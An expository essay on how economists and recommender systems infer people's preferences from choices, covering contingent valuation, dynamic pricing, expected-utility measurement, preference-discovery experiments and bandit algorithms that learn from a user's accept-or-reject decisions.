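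This search is efficient but can't recover from a mistaken answer. If she mistakenly says no to 50, the seller rules out every higher price, and her next six honest answers lead him to a price just below 50. A method that moves the price up a little after each yes and down a little after each no is slower but can recover. The result is also an amount of money, which depends on her income as well as on how much she would enjoy the concert, so two people who would each pay 63 may not have the same true utility for it.

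Economists use questions like these to value things that nobody sells. In a *contingent valuation* survey, respondents say whether they would pay a stated amount to, for example, protect a wetland. The amount usually varies between respondents, and the aim is to estimate the average value across the population, so the "noise" is now mostly differences between people. Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen (1991), in *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, compared asking one question with asking two, where the second amount is higher after a yes and lower after a no. They proved that the second question improves precision in large samples, and found in a survey of Californians about wetlands in the San Joaquin Valley that the gain can be "very substantial".

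By the information formula, if people's values are normally distributed and the first amount asked about equals the average, one question keeps 64% of the information about that average. A follow-up question, with the amount roughly one standard deviation higher after a yes or lower after a no, raises this to 88%. A follow-up helps much more when the researcher's first guess is bad. If the first amount is two standard deviations below the average, the single question keeps only 13%, and asking those who said yes about the average raises this to about 70%.

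But this calculation assumes that a respondent has the same value in mind for both answers. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* drops that assumption and finds that the two values are highly correlated but "definitely not identical". Treating them as identical can severely distort the results. The values may differ because a second price makes people suspect that they are haggling. Calia and Strazzera, in *Bias and Efficiency of Single vs Double Bound Models for Contingent Valuation*, also note that the single question is easier to implement, which is another reason to prefer it even though it yields less information per respondent.

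In a real market, each question also costs money, because a price that is too high loses the sale and one that is too low gives away revenue. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, the study of this problem began with a 2003 paper by Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton. They consider a seller with unlimited copies of a product, such as a song, who quotes a price to each of $T$ buyers in turn. Regret here is the revenue the seller loses compared with charging the best fixed price from the start.

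*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) reports that if every buyer has the same value, the lowest achievable regret grows only like $\log\log T$. A refusal loses the whole sale, while a sale at a slightly low price loses only the difference, so the seller does better to raise the price in small steps than to halve the range each time. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1, and the seller has narrowed the value to a range of width $w$. He starts at the bottom of the range and raises the price in steps of $w^2$ until someone refuses. There are at most $1/w$ steps, and each sale loses at most $w$, so the sales together lose at most 1, and the one refusal loses at most 1 more. The range is now only $w^2$ wide, and he starts again. Five rounds narrow the range from a half to less than a billionth, so over a million buyers he loses at most about ten times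 the highest possible price.

Regret is far greater if values vary. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) gives Kleinberg and Leighton's result for buyers whose values are drawn at random from an unknown distribution. No algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, and theirs achieves about $\sqrt{T \log T}$ under some conditions on demand. For a million buyers, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 (ignoring constants). The seller faces the same problem with one buyer whose sense of the value varies independently from offer to offer. Noise was useful for estimating utility at a fixed threshold, but it makes the seller lose much more revenue while finding a good price.

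In practice, learning can be slower than these rates suggest. In simulations, *Learning the Demand Curve in Posted-Price Digital Goods Auctions* found standard bandit algorithms too slow to be practical, even for simple populations of buyers. It got better results by building in assumptions about demand, such as that people are less likely to buy at higher prices. Kleinberg and Leighton's bound for a fixed value assumes that buyers don't try to influence later prices. A regular customer who notices that refusals bring the price down has a reason to refuse prices below her value, and then a no is no longer evidence that the price was above it.

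### Asking with gambles

Gambles can reveal the relative sizes of gaps without any money. For example, they can separate the listener's true utilities from the stretched ones, which put blues at 71, jazz at 70 and opera at 1. Offer her a choice between jazz for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of blues and a 20% chance of opera. If she maximises expected utility, the true numbers make the gamble worth

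$$0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 7.4,$$

so she takes it. On the stretched numbers the gamble is worth 57 and jazz 70, and she would choose jazz. A single answer rules out one of the two.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this idea into a theorem in the 1940s. If a person's ranking of gambles satisfies certain axioms, there is a utility function $u$ such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The main axiom is that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical. Any other function that represents her ranking by expected utility has the form $\alpha u + \beta$ with $\alpha$ positive, so only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

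We can measure the function by setting opera at 0 and blues at 1, then finding the chance of blues at which she is indifferent between another kind of music and a gamble between blues and opera. For jazz it is 75%, since $0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 1 = 7$. For folk it is 62.5%. The gap between blues and jazz is therefore twice the gap between jazz and folk, as in her true utilities. If she answers without noise, seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find each percentage to within one point.

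It is less clear what the resulting number measures. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the axioms assume only a ranking of gambles, and any increasing transformation of expected utility represents that ranking equally well. They call the utility function "relatively cardinal" because it is unique up to zero point and unit only for someone who has already decided to use the expected-utility formula. For example, a cautious listener might refuse to give up folk for less than an 85% chance of blues. Her utility for folk would then be 0.85, which would help to predict her other gambles. But the figure combines how much she enjoys folk with how much she dislikes risk, so we can't conclude from it that folk is nearly as good for her as blues.

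Baccelli and Mongin still cautiously defend the possibility of basing cardinal utilities on choices. They split the traditional view into three claims: that utility only represents preferences, that preferences only order options, and that choices show only this order. An economist can accept the first and reject the other two. In 1935 the economist R. G. D. Allen wrote that comparisons between increments of preference could rest only on introspection or on asking people. Choices between gambles can provide at least some of that information, if the person treats risk as the theory requires.

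*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) uses the theory to learn a utility function from ordinary clicks. The system recommends products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares. It shows a user eight shares with their monthly returns for the past two years, and the user clicks on the most attractive, then the next, and so on. The system assumes that the user prefers earlier clicks to later ones, and the last share clicked to all the unclicked ones. This gives seven comparisons, considerably more than eight separate yes-or-no answers against an unknown alternative would provide.

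Each comparison becomes an inequality between two expected utilities. The system starts by setting the utility of a 20% loss at 0 and that of a 20% gain at 1, which fixes the scale. After every list, it picks the increasing utility curve that satisfies the new inequalities and has the smallest area between it and the previous curve. A second version allows for mistaken clicks by letting the curve violate an inequality for a penalty, which is larger for pairs whose expected utilities are far apart on the current curve. The system then draws the next eight shares at random, favouring those with high expected utility.

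Wei and Liu tested IncVNM on a simulated, risk-averse investor, using 463 shares from the S&P 500 and returns from January 2022 to April 2026. They used 580 lists and averaged the results over 15 runs. They scored each method by taking the eight shares it ranked highest and adding up how many places each was from its correct position. IncVNM scored 7, or about one place per share, when the investor made no errors. A simple formula that subtracts the variance of a share's returns from their average scored 117, and another method that learned from the same kind of clicks scored 120. When half of the click sequences contained an error, IncVNM's score rose to 18 and the other click-based method's rose to 150.

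The lists that the investor actually saw scored worse, because IncVNM keeps exploring and doesn't always show its own top eight. They scored 49 without errors and 125 with errors in half of the sequences. The second score is slightly worse than the 117 of the simple formula, which ignores clicks. Wei and Liu nevertheless describe their system as the best at recommendation at every error rate.

Wei and Liu leave experiments with real users to future work. Their simulated investor ranks shares by expected utility, as the theorem requires, and its utility function stays the same through all 580 lists. A real investor might not know how bad a 20% loss is until they have had one.

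## Do people discover what they like by trying things, and what do their choices mean meanwhile?

The methods in the last section work best for people who have fixed tastes and know what they are. It is an empirical question whether real people are more like the listener in the first example, who had fixed tastes but was still discovering them.

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, the economist Charles Plott (1996) proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, that people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are. In his view, people choose short-sightedly and inconsistently in an unfamiliar task. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, their choices settle into the consistent pattern that economic theory assumes. A rival view, more common in psychology, is that people often have no stable preference to discover, so they construct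 one when they have to choose. In those cases, an observer would have no fixed true utility to infer.

*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) reviews evidence that gives Plott some support. In the Allais paradox, many people make a pair of choices between gambles that violates the main axiom of expected utility. Repeating the choices doesn't make violations less common, but seeing how the gambles turn out does. People may be learning about gambles, however, rather than about their tastes. As for tastes, people seem fairly good at predicting how much they will enjoy familiar, immediate experiences, but they make systematic errors when predicting their future happiness.

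In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the music example. In each of 50 rounds, people picked a style, heard a one-minute sample and rated it on a 10-point scale. One group of 68 chose among pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues. Another group of 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, which few of them were likely to know.

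Both groups sampled widely for about 12 rounds and then narrowed their choices, as we would expect from people who are finding out what they like. The researchers measured how narrow the choices were by summing the squared shares of each style, which gives 0.25 for someone who divides their time equally and 1 for someone who always picks the same style. The average rose from 0.42 to 0.54 for familiar music and from 0.29 to 0.37 for unfamiliar music, then stayed about level. The familiar group also enjoyed classical music and jazz more than their past listening suggested, although how often someone listens to a style is only a rough measure of how much they expect to like it.

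### What people never find out

Researchers can't easily tell whether someone has discovered their real tastes, because nobody else knows what those are. Delaney and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning tastes to people. They recruited 646 people online to buy imaginary fruit. Each of ten fruits had a fixed value to the buyer of between 50 and 80 points, which the researchers converted into money at the end. Buyers didn't see these values, only a starting guess for each fruit, equal to the true value plus a random error of up to 25 points either way for some people and up to 49 for others.

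Bread was always on sale and always worth 65. Each fruit was on sale in a quarter or half of the rounds, on average. Each unit cost 1, and people had 3 or 6 to spend per round. Once someone bought a unit of a fruit, the software replaced the guess with the fruit's true value.

Among people who played 20 rounds, 50% tried every good, and 58% tried every fruit that was better than bread. Among those who played 10 rounds, the figures were 16% and 26%. In the last three rounds, 86% of the 20-round group bought nothing new. Their choices would have looked like settled preferences, although many had not tried every fruit they would have preferred to bread.

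The mistakes reduced their earnings only slightly. In the last round, the 20-round group earned on average 95.4% of what they could have earned with full knowledge. But the experiment limited the possible losses, since someone who bought only bread would have earned at least 65/80, or 81%. A person choosing a career or a home could lose much more.

People's guesses also became too pessimistic. They were right on average at the start, but after 20 rounds their guesses about fruits they had never tried were about 15 points too low. The listener's estimate of jazz likewise stayed at 3 because she stopped playing it. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) also conclude from a general model that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at true preferences.

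This experiment shows what happens if people have to learn their tastes by trying things. It can't show that they do, because the researchers designed it so that participants had to. It also made learning unusually easy, since one purchase revealed a good's exact value, whereas a listener learns only a little about jazz from one piece. Some of the inconsistency did not come from learning, because in 21% of choices people bought a good they had tried when a better one they had also tried was available.

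### Do tastes hold still?

Like most bandit algorithms, Plott's hypothesis also requires tastes to stay fixed while people discover them. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this with 316 online workers. Each person read 50 comics in under half an hour and rated how much they enjoyed each one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: two political (one liberal, one conservative), one about a family, one about an office and one of stand-alone gags.

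The main test compared two groups who read the same comics in different orders. Forty people cycled through the five series, while 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If each series had a fixed average reward, the order shouldn't have affected the average ratings.

The group that alternated rated three of the five series higher: the liberal political comics by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), the conservative ones by 0.45 and the family ones by 0.29. The other two series showed no clear difference. The effects are small, and the intervals are probably too narrow because the researchers resampled individual ratings rather than people, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar.

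The averages combine opposite effects in two groups of readers. People who didn't read comics every day gave higher ratings when the series alternated, by 0.55 to 1.48 points depending on the series, while daily readers gave lower ratings, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. Each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people, so the difference needs replication.

Few people read 50 comics in one sitting, so boredom may explain much of the result. Boredom also matters for recommender systems. In the music experiment, average ratings fell in the second half for both groups, even though people were more likely to choose their favourites by then.

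### Three explanations for one change of mind

Suppose the listener skips jazz in March and plays it in September. The radio is worth 5 to her both times, and we can ignore random noise in her choices. At least three histories could explain the change.

| What happened | True utility in March | Estimate in March | True utility in September | Estimate in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learned about a fixed taste | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
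| Her taste changed independently | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| The service's offers changed her taste | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

In the first history, a friend played her some good jazz over the summer. In the second, she took up the saxophone. In the third, the service added jazz-influenced pop to her playlists all summer, and she acquired a taste for jazz.

The log shows a skip followed by a play in all three histories. More offers after September wouldn't help distinguish them, because by then her true utility and her estimate are the same in each. Asking her in September how much she enjoys jazz wouldn't help either.

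If she had agreed to listen to several jazz pieces in March, the service could have distinguished the first history from the other two by asking how much she expected to enjoy them and how much she did. In the first history, she expects 3 and gets about 7. In the other two, she expects 3 and gets about 3. The service can't count on her remembering this later. When Liu and colleagues asked people whether they had rated particular comics 5 or higher, the groups were right only 58% to 77% of the time, although they were right about 90% of the time about whether they had read a comic at all.

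The last two rows of the table are identical, so even someone who knew all her utilities and estimates couldn't tell them apart. They differ in what would have happened if the service had made other offers. To find that out, the service could add jazz-influenced pop to the playlists of a random half of similar listeners and see whether more of them play jazz in September than listeners in the other half.

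If they do, the offers caused the change. But the service still couldn't tell from plays and skips alone whether it had given people a new taste or helped them discover an old one. It would need both the random assignment and the ratings to find out.

The comics experiment had both. Its participants rated each comic after reading it, so the ratings measured realised rewards and not estimates. Learning about a fixed taste would not have changed the average rating of the same ten comics. The result is therefore evidence that recommendations can change how much people enjoy things, at least slightly and for half an hour. (Another possibility is that people rated each comic relative to the last few they had read, so that the order changed their use of the scale more than their enjoyment.)

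### Accepting something for what it teaches

A fourth possible explanation is that in September the listener still expects to dislike jazz and plays it to find out whether she is right.

Take a genre she has never heard, such as fado, a style of Portuguese song. She thinks there is a 25% chance that she would love it, at 10, and a 75% chance that it would be worth only 2 to her. Her current estimate is therefore

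$$0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 2 = 4,$$

which is worse than the radio at 5. Suppose she has two evenings, the service offers fado on both, and one hearing is enough to settle the question.

If she skips fado tonight, she learns nothing, so she skips it tomorrow as well and gets 5 + 5 = 10. If she plays it tonight, she expects 4. Tomorrow she will play it again if she loved it and go back to the radio if she didn't, for an average of $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 5 = 6.25$. Her expected total is 10.25, so she should play it tonight, even though she will probably dislike it.

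Trying fado tonight lowers her enjoyment by 1 point on average, but raises tomorrow's by an average of 1.25. What she learns is worth more if she has more evenings left to use it. With ten more evenings, she should try fado even if she thinks there is only a 6% chance she'll love it.

An observer who took her play as a sign that she expected fado to be better than the radio would be wrong. If $\hat\mu$ is her estimate and $I$ is the value of what she would learn, then she accepts when

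$$\hat\mu + I > 5.$$

If she learns nothing from the radio, a skip still shows that her estimate is below 5, because $I$ can't be negative. A play shows only that her estimate plus the value of the information is more than 5. This is another reason to treat rejections as more informative than acceptances, as Yao and colleagues do. Her choices also become easier to interpret when she has few chances left to use what she learns. On the second evening, for example, she plays fado only if she likes it better than the radio.

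### How far people explore

In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, Zhang and Yu (2013) analysed the choices of 451 people who each played 20 bandit games, with four options and 15 trials per game. Each option had a fixed chance of paying out, and people were told so in the instructions.

Zhang and Yu compared several models by how well they predicted each choice. The best one, the *knowledge gradient*, gives each option a score of

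$$\text{estimated reward} + (\text{trials left after this one}) \times v,$$

where $v$ is how much one more try of that option would be expected to raise the best available estimate. The fado calculation follows the same logic. In both, a person values information for its later use but looks only one experiment ahead.

The best-fitting version also assumed that people expected the options to change about once every five trials. Someone with that belief gives less weight to old results and keeps rechecking the options. Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, because the screen displayed every past win and loss. However, this version's advantage over the same rule with fixed beliefs was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$). When the researchers fitted the models to each person separately, a cruder rule that usually picks the best-looking option and otherwise picks at random did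 about as well overall.

The fruit experiment also gives mixed evidence. When people had more rounds left, they departed more often from the purchases that looked best for the current round, as they should if they value information. But in the first round, people with 20 rounds ahead of them tried fewer goods than people with 10, when they should have tried more.

In the music experiment, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues estimate that people chose a style other than the one with the highest predicted enjoyment 62% of the time for unfamiliar music and 45% for familiar music. People probably made some of these choices for variety. For unfamiliar music, those who explored more in the first 12 rounds gave the same average rating over the whole experiment as those who explored less.

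An observer therefore can't assume that people always take what they currently like best, or that they explore as well as a good algorithm would. A model of a learning user has to assume something about how the user chooses while learning, and the conclusions about true utilities will depend on that assumption.

### What economic theory can recover

Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, asks what an observer can infer about someone who learns their tastes by consuming. In his model, a person chooses something to consume now, $c$, together with a menu $A$ from which to choose later. She values the pair at

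$$W(c, A) = E[u(c)] + \delta\, E\Big[\max_{q \in A} E[u(q) \mid u(c)]\Big].$$

The first term is what she expects to get from $c$. The second is what she expects to get from her later choice, which she will make knowing how much she liked $c$, and $\delta$ is the weight she puts on that later period. With $\delta = 1$, this is the calculation for fado.

Cooke's example is Alice, who knows what she thinks of the bus but has never used Uber. On what she believes is the last day of her commute, she takes the bus. She then learns that she will be commuting for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. A standard revealed-preference analysis would treat these choices as contradictory. In Cooke's model, she expects to prefer the bus throughout, but she tries Uber once she can use what she learns on later trips.

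He defines experimentation as preferring one option when a person's later choice is fixed and another when she will be free to choose. If she switches this way between two options, and will later choose between the same two, she must be unsure which she likes better.

The service can also learn her estimate from the switch if it can vary the radio station offered as the alternative to fado. If the listener knows she will hear the station tomorrow whatever happens, she plays fado tonight only if the station is worth less than 4. If she can choose tomorrow, she plays fado tonight as long as the station is worth less than 5.2. She therefore switches for stations worth between 4 and 5.2, and Cooke proves that the lower end of this range is her expected utility for the new option.

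With more elaborate questions, an observer can recover the probabilities behind the estimate. Suppose she will hear fado tonight and can choose tomorrow between fado and a station worth 6. That choice is worth $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 6 = 7$ to her. If the station is worth 7 instead, the choice is worth 7.75. Raising the station's value by one point adds 0.75 because she thinks there is a 75% chance she will choose it.

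All of this is information about what she believes. Her true utility for fado is either 2 or 10, and she would make the same choices on the first evening either way. Cooke's model also rules out changing tastes and habit formation, so it cannot represent the effect that Liu and colleagues found in comics readers.

Cooke acknowledges that choices between menus are hard to observe. He suggests instead comparing people who face different futures, such as two patients with identical symptoms of depression, only one of whom will return to the doctor. If the doctor prescribes them different drugs, she may be experimenting on the one who will return. A music service could similarly compare long-term subscribers with people on the last day of a free trial, though the two groups may also differ in their tastes.

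In *Learning the Krepsian State*, Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016) study someone who learns only which of two things she prefers, once she has tried both. They show that an observer can work out which rankings she considers possible by offering her menus of plans that extend over several periods. Suppose each plan specifies jazz or folk on the first evening, jazz or techno on the second, and folk or techno on the third. The plan "jazz, jazz, folk" is best only for a person who ranks jazz first, folk second and techno last. She gains nothing from an extra plan if the menu already contains the best plan for every ranking she thinks possible. So if a menu contains the best plan for every other ranking, and she would give something up to have "jazz, jazz, folk" added, she must think it possible that she ranks jazz first, folk second and techno last.

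The method needs no gambles or prices, but it recovers only ordinal rankings, and it assumes that her tastes for things she has already tried stay the same. It also requires her to choose between menus before she knows what she likes, but an accept and reject log records only choices from menus the service has already set.

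## How many more offers does it take to find the best option from choices than from rewards?

Yao and colleagues assume that a learning user decides by her confidence intervals, and they calculate how many offers a service needs to find her best option with an error probability of at most δ. The number would grow like log(1/δ) if the service could see her rewards, but it grows like 1/δ when the service sees only acceptances and rejections, at least for the standard version of their user. Lowering the error probability from 1% to 0.01% doubles log(1/δ) but multiplies 1/δ by 100.

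### How the listener decides

The service offers one of $K$ options at a time and, as before, sees only whether the listener accepts. Her rewards scatter around an option's true utility with a standard deviation of 1. For each option she has tried, she keeps the average of her rewards and an interval around it,

$$\hat\mu_i \pm \sqrt{\frac{\Gamma}{n_i}}, \qquad \Gamma = 2\alpha \log(\rho n),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times she has accepted option $i$ and $n$ is the number of times she has accepted anything. (If the formula makes Γ negative, it counts as 0.) She rejects an offer only if the lower end of some other option's interval is at or above the upper end of this one's. She always accepts an option she has never tried.

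α describes how keen she is to explore. A larger α gives wider intervals, so she keeps accepting doubtful options for longer. ρ represents her confidence, which may change over time within fixed limits, for example as she accepts a larger share of the offers. When α and ρ both equal 1, the intervals are those of UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that always takes the option whose interval has the highest upper end.

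Each new try narrows an option's interval. The intervals of options she doesn't try slowly widen, because $n$ goes up whatever she accepts, so she can start accepting an option she has been rejecting. She also never rejects every option, because no other interval can lie entirely above the one with the highest lower end.

Here she compares an offer with the other things the service might have offered, rather than with the radio from the earlier examples. The service doesn't know which of those alternatives made her say no.

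### One dull piece of jazz

For example, jazz might be worth 7 and folk 6, with rewards that scatter by 2 points. If we subtract 5 and divide by the scatter, jazz is worth 1.0 and folk 0.5. We set α and ρ to 1 and assume the listener has heard one piece of each.

Now $n = 2$, so Γ is $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$ and each interval reaches 1.18 to either side. She rejects jazz if the folk piece was better than the jazz piece by at least 2.35. On average the folk piece is 0.5 worse, and the difference between two single pieces has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the probability is

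$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.35 + 0.5}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 2.2\%.$$

Suppose the jazz piece was worth −0.9 and the folk piece 1.6. Her interval for jazz then ends at 0.28, below the 0.42 where her interval for folk starts, so she rejects jazz even though it is the better option.

Offering jazz again right away is useless because she learns nothing by rejecting it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) call this a vicious circle in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, which deals with options described by features.

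In this model, a second piece of folk can break the circle. If it is worth 0.5, her average for folk drops to 1.05 and Γ rises to 2.20. The folk interval then starts at 0.00, and the jazz interval, still based on a single piece, extends up to 0.58. The intervals overlap, so she would accept jazz. Any second folk piece worth less than about 1.66 would have this effect, and the chance of hearing one is 88%.

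Even so, her rejection was better evidence than an acceptance would have been. After one piece of each, she rejects folk 9.5% of the time and jazz 2.2% of the time, so a rejection is more than four times as likely for the worse option. An acceptance is almost equally likely for both, at 91% for folk and 98% for jazz. An observer who starts with no idea which is better should be 81% sure that a rejected option is the worse one, but only 52% sure that an accepted option is the better one.

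However, an observer who needs to be 99% sure can't act on a rejection this early. A service that dropped an option after its first rejection could lose jazz 2.2% of the time on the third offer alone.

### First experience, then elimination

Yao and colleagues' algorithm, BAIR (short for "Best Arm Identification under Revealed preferences"), deals with this by ignoring early rejections. In its first phase, the service only tries to get the listener to accept things:

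1. It offers every option once, sets aside the ones she rejects, and goes round the rest again until she has rejected each option once.
2. It then picks an option and offers it repeatedly until she rejects it, moves on to the next, and starts a new round once she has rejected them all.
3. It stops when she has accepted a set number of offers, $N_1$.

Repeating an option until she rejects it keeps the number of wasted offers low. She rejects an option only when its average is below another option's by at least the sum of their half-widths. The service then doesn't offer that option again for the rest of the round, so its average stays the same. By the end of the round, her highest average has fallen by at least $2\sqrt{\Gamma/n}$. Her averages can fall only as far as chance allows, which limits the number of rounds. For five options, 1,000 acceptances and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 118 rounds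 and 590 rejections. In simulations the number is much smaller.

In the second phase, the service always offers the remaining option that she has accepted least often, and it drops an option for good as soon as she rejects it. It picks the last option left as the best. Offering the least-accepted option keeps the intervals at similar widths, so no option survives merely because she has rarely been offered it.

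How long this takes depends on when her intervals for jazz and folk separate. If her averages exactly equal the true utilities, she needs about 190 pieces of each when α = 1, and about 430 of each when α = 2, which makes her explore more. The 95% intervals in the first example separated after only a little over 64, but these intervals have to be wider because she checks them at every offer.

The length of the second phase grows only like log(1/δ), as it would if the service saw rewards. Yao and colleagues conclude that once the listener has enough experience, learning from her decisions is no harder than learning from rewards. The extra offers are needed to give her that experience.

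### Why the first phase is so long

If she rejects the best option in the second phase, some other option's interval lies above the best option's interval. This is impossible if both intervals contain the true utilities, so at least one of them does not.

The chance of a miss follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray. For rewards like these, the average of $n_i$ of them is off by more than $w$ with probability at most $2e^{-n_i w^2/2}$. Her half-width is $w = \sqrt{\Gamma/n_i}$, so the $n_i$ cancels:

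$$2e^{-\Gamma/2} = 2e^{-\alpha\log(\rho n)} = 2(\rho n)^{-\alpha}.$$

With $K$ options, the chance that any of the intervals misses is at most $2K(\rho n)^{-\alpha}$. For this to be no more than δ, she needs to have accepted

$$n = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

offers, and this is the length BAIR uses for its first phase. (The inequality applies to a moment fixed in advance, whereas the moment of a rejection depends on the rewards. Dealing with that properly would add logarithmic factors but leave the power of δ unchanged.)

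For five kinds of music, a 1% chance of error and ρ = 1, the formula gives 1,000 acceptances if α = 1, which is 50 hours of music at three minutes a piece. If α = 2, it gives about 32 acceptances, or an hour and a half. For a less adventurous listener with α = 0.5, it gives a million acceptances.

A service that saw the rewards could build its own intervals and choose their width. To reduce its chance of error from 1% to 0.01%, it would widen them by a factor of about 1.4 and collect about twice as much data. But a service that sees only choices can't widen the listener's intervals. She becomes more careful only as $n$ grows, so the service has to keep her listening until she is careful enough.

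Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, established how many trials are necessary when the rewards are visible. For two options with normally distributed rewards, a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of Δ between the true utilities, any method with error at most δ needs on average at least

$$\frac{8}{\Delta^2}\,(1-2\delta)\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

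trials, and their algorithm, Track-and-Stop, approaches this minimum as δ goes to 0. The table compares that minimum for jazz and folk (Δ = 0.5) with the length of BAIR's first phase.

| Allowed error δ | Minimum trials if rewards are visible | First phase, α = 1 | First phase, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 40 | 7 |
| 1% | 144 | 400 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 221 | 4,000 | 64 |
| 0.01% | 295 | 40,000 | 200 |

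The last two columns leave out the second phase, in which the listener's intervals have to separate. If her listening is evenly divided, this takes about 380 acceptances in total when α = 1 and about 870 when α = 2, including those from the first phase. When α = 2, the number of offers needed is limited by her own indecision, not the first phase, at all of these error levels. When α = 1, the first phase becomes the main limit at an error level of about 1%, and at 0.01% it accounts for nearly all the offers.

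### Two tastes, one log

Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the long first phase, by constructing two cases that the service can't tell apart.

In the first case, jazz is much worse than folk. In the second, jazz is slightly better than folk, but the first jazz piece the listener hears happens to be terrible. In both cases, every other kind of music is so bad that she never goes back to it. Either way, she accepts each kind once, then accepts folk and rejects everything else. The service has to name the best kind, and if it names folk, it is wrong in the second case.

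It can wait for her to give jazz another chance, but this may take a very long time. Suppose the first jazz piece was worth $s$ less than folk, which she now knows well. With ρ = 1, she accepts jazz again once its interval has stretched far enough to reach folk's, which requires roughly

$$\sqrt{2\alpha \log n} > s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > e^{s^2/2\alpha}.$$

If α is 1, that takes 90 acceptances when $s$ is 3, about 3,000 when $s$ is 4, and about 270,000 when $s$ is 5. If α is 2, it takes only about 9, 55 and 520. When jazz is really about as good as folk, the chance of a first piece this bad is roughly $e^{-s^2/2}$, so at α = 1 an accident with a chance of one in a thousand takes about a thousand acceptances to correct. To be wrong no more than δ of the time, a service has to collect enough acceptances to correct every accident more likely than δ, which for a general α is about $\delta^{-1/\alpha}$.

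The service needs these extra offers even when jazz really is bad. The log doesn't show whether a listener who gave up on jazz after one piece was right or mistaken, so the guarantee requires keeping both kinds of listener listening to jazz.

The formal lower bound is $\delta^{-1/\alpha + c}/\rho_0$ acceptances, where $\rho_0$ is the smallest value ρ can take and $c$ can be any positive number below 1/2. This matches the power of δ in BAIR's first phase almost exactly. However, the first phase also grows like $K^{1/\alpha}$, where $K$ is the number of options, while the lower bound doesn't grow with $K$. Yao and colleagues leave the right dependence on $K$ as an open question.

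In this construction, the gap between jazz, the unlucky option, and folk shrinks as δ does. With two options, α = ρ = 1 and 1,000 acceptances, the gap is 0.12, so naming the wrong winner would leave the listener only slightly worse off. The result doesn't depend on this near tie, though. If the gap were fixed, the first piece would have to be somewhat worse for her to be misled, which would happen less often but leave the power of δ unchanged in the limit.

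A better reason for caution is that the theorem is about very small δ. In the same example, the first jazz piece has to fall 4.1 standard deviations short of its true utility, which has a chance of about 1 in 55,000, far below 1 in 1,000. The upper bound is also loose, because if rewards are normal, Hoeffding's inequality overstates the chance of a given interval missing by a factor of ten at 1,000 acceptances. The theory is thus a good guide to how the number of offers needed grows, but a much weaker guide to how many a service needs for an error of 1%.

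Algorithms can make the same mistake as the listener. Garivier and Kaufmann warn that a bandit algorithm can abandon an option because of a bad first estimate and never collect the data that would correct the estimate. They prevent this by forcing the algorithm to try every option often enough. The music service can't do the same with the listener, because it can offer her jazz but can't make her play it.

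### Is the single bit to blame?

The service gets only one bit per offer, but it needs far fewer of these one-bit answers when the person already knows her tastes, so the one-bit limit doesn't explain the whole gap. If a listener knows what she likes but her mood varies, so that she picks jazz over folk 60% of the time, the service could ask her repeatedly and go with the majority. About 130 independent answers would reduce the chance of error to 1%, and about 330 would reduce it to 0.01%.

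*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) analyses the general version of this problem, with many options and a fixed probability for the outcome of each comparison. The goal is to find the option that beats every other one more than half the time. To rule out the other options, the service can compare each with the winner or look for another option that clearly beats it. Clear defeats take fewer comparisons to confirm if the winner is nearly tied with several options, but finding them also takes comparisons. The paper works out the best compromise between the two approaches. For a fixed set of options, the number of comparisons still grows only like log(1/δ).

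The moody listener's mistakes are independent, so they average out. But the learning listener can reject jazz twenty times in a row because of one dull piece, and the last nineteen rejections add no information.

It also matters who decides what the bit means. In *One-bit feedback is sufficient for upper confidence bound policies* (2020), a decision maker chooses options without seeing the rewards. An observer who sees them sends back one bit per round, describing the average rewards so far in messages that gradually get longer and more precise. In the long run, regret is the same as if the decision maker saw the rewards directly. The listener could do this only by using plays and skips as a code for these averages, which would mean skipping music she wants to hear.

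*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) models another solution, in which the service can offer the user a payment for choosing a particular option. The user picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and payment. The service sees the choice and its own reward, but not the user's reward. After one piece of each, the listener in the example put jazz at −0.9 and folk at 1.6. A payment worth slightly more than 2.5 would get her to choose jazz again, so she would begin to learn that her estimate was wrong.

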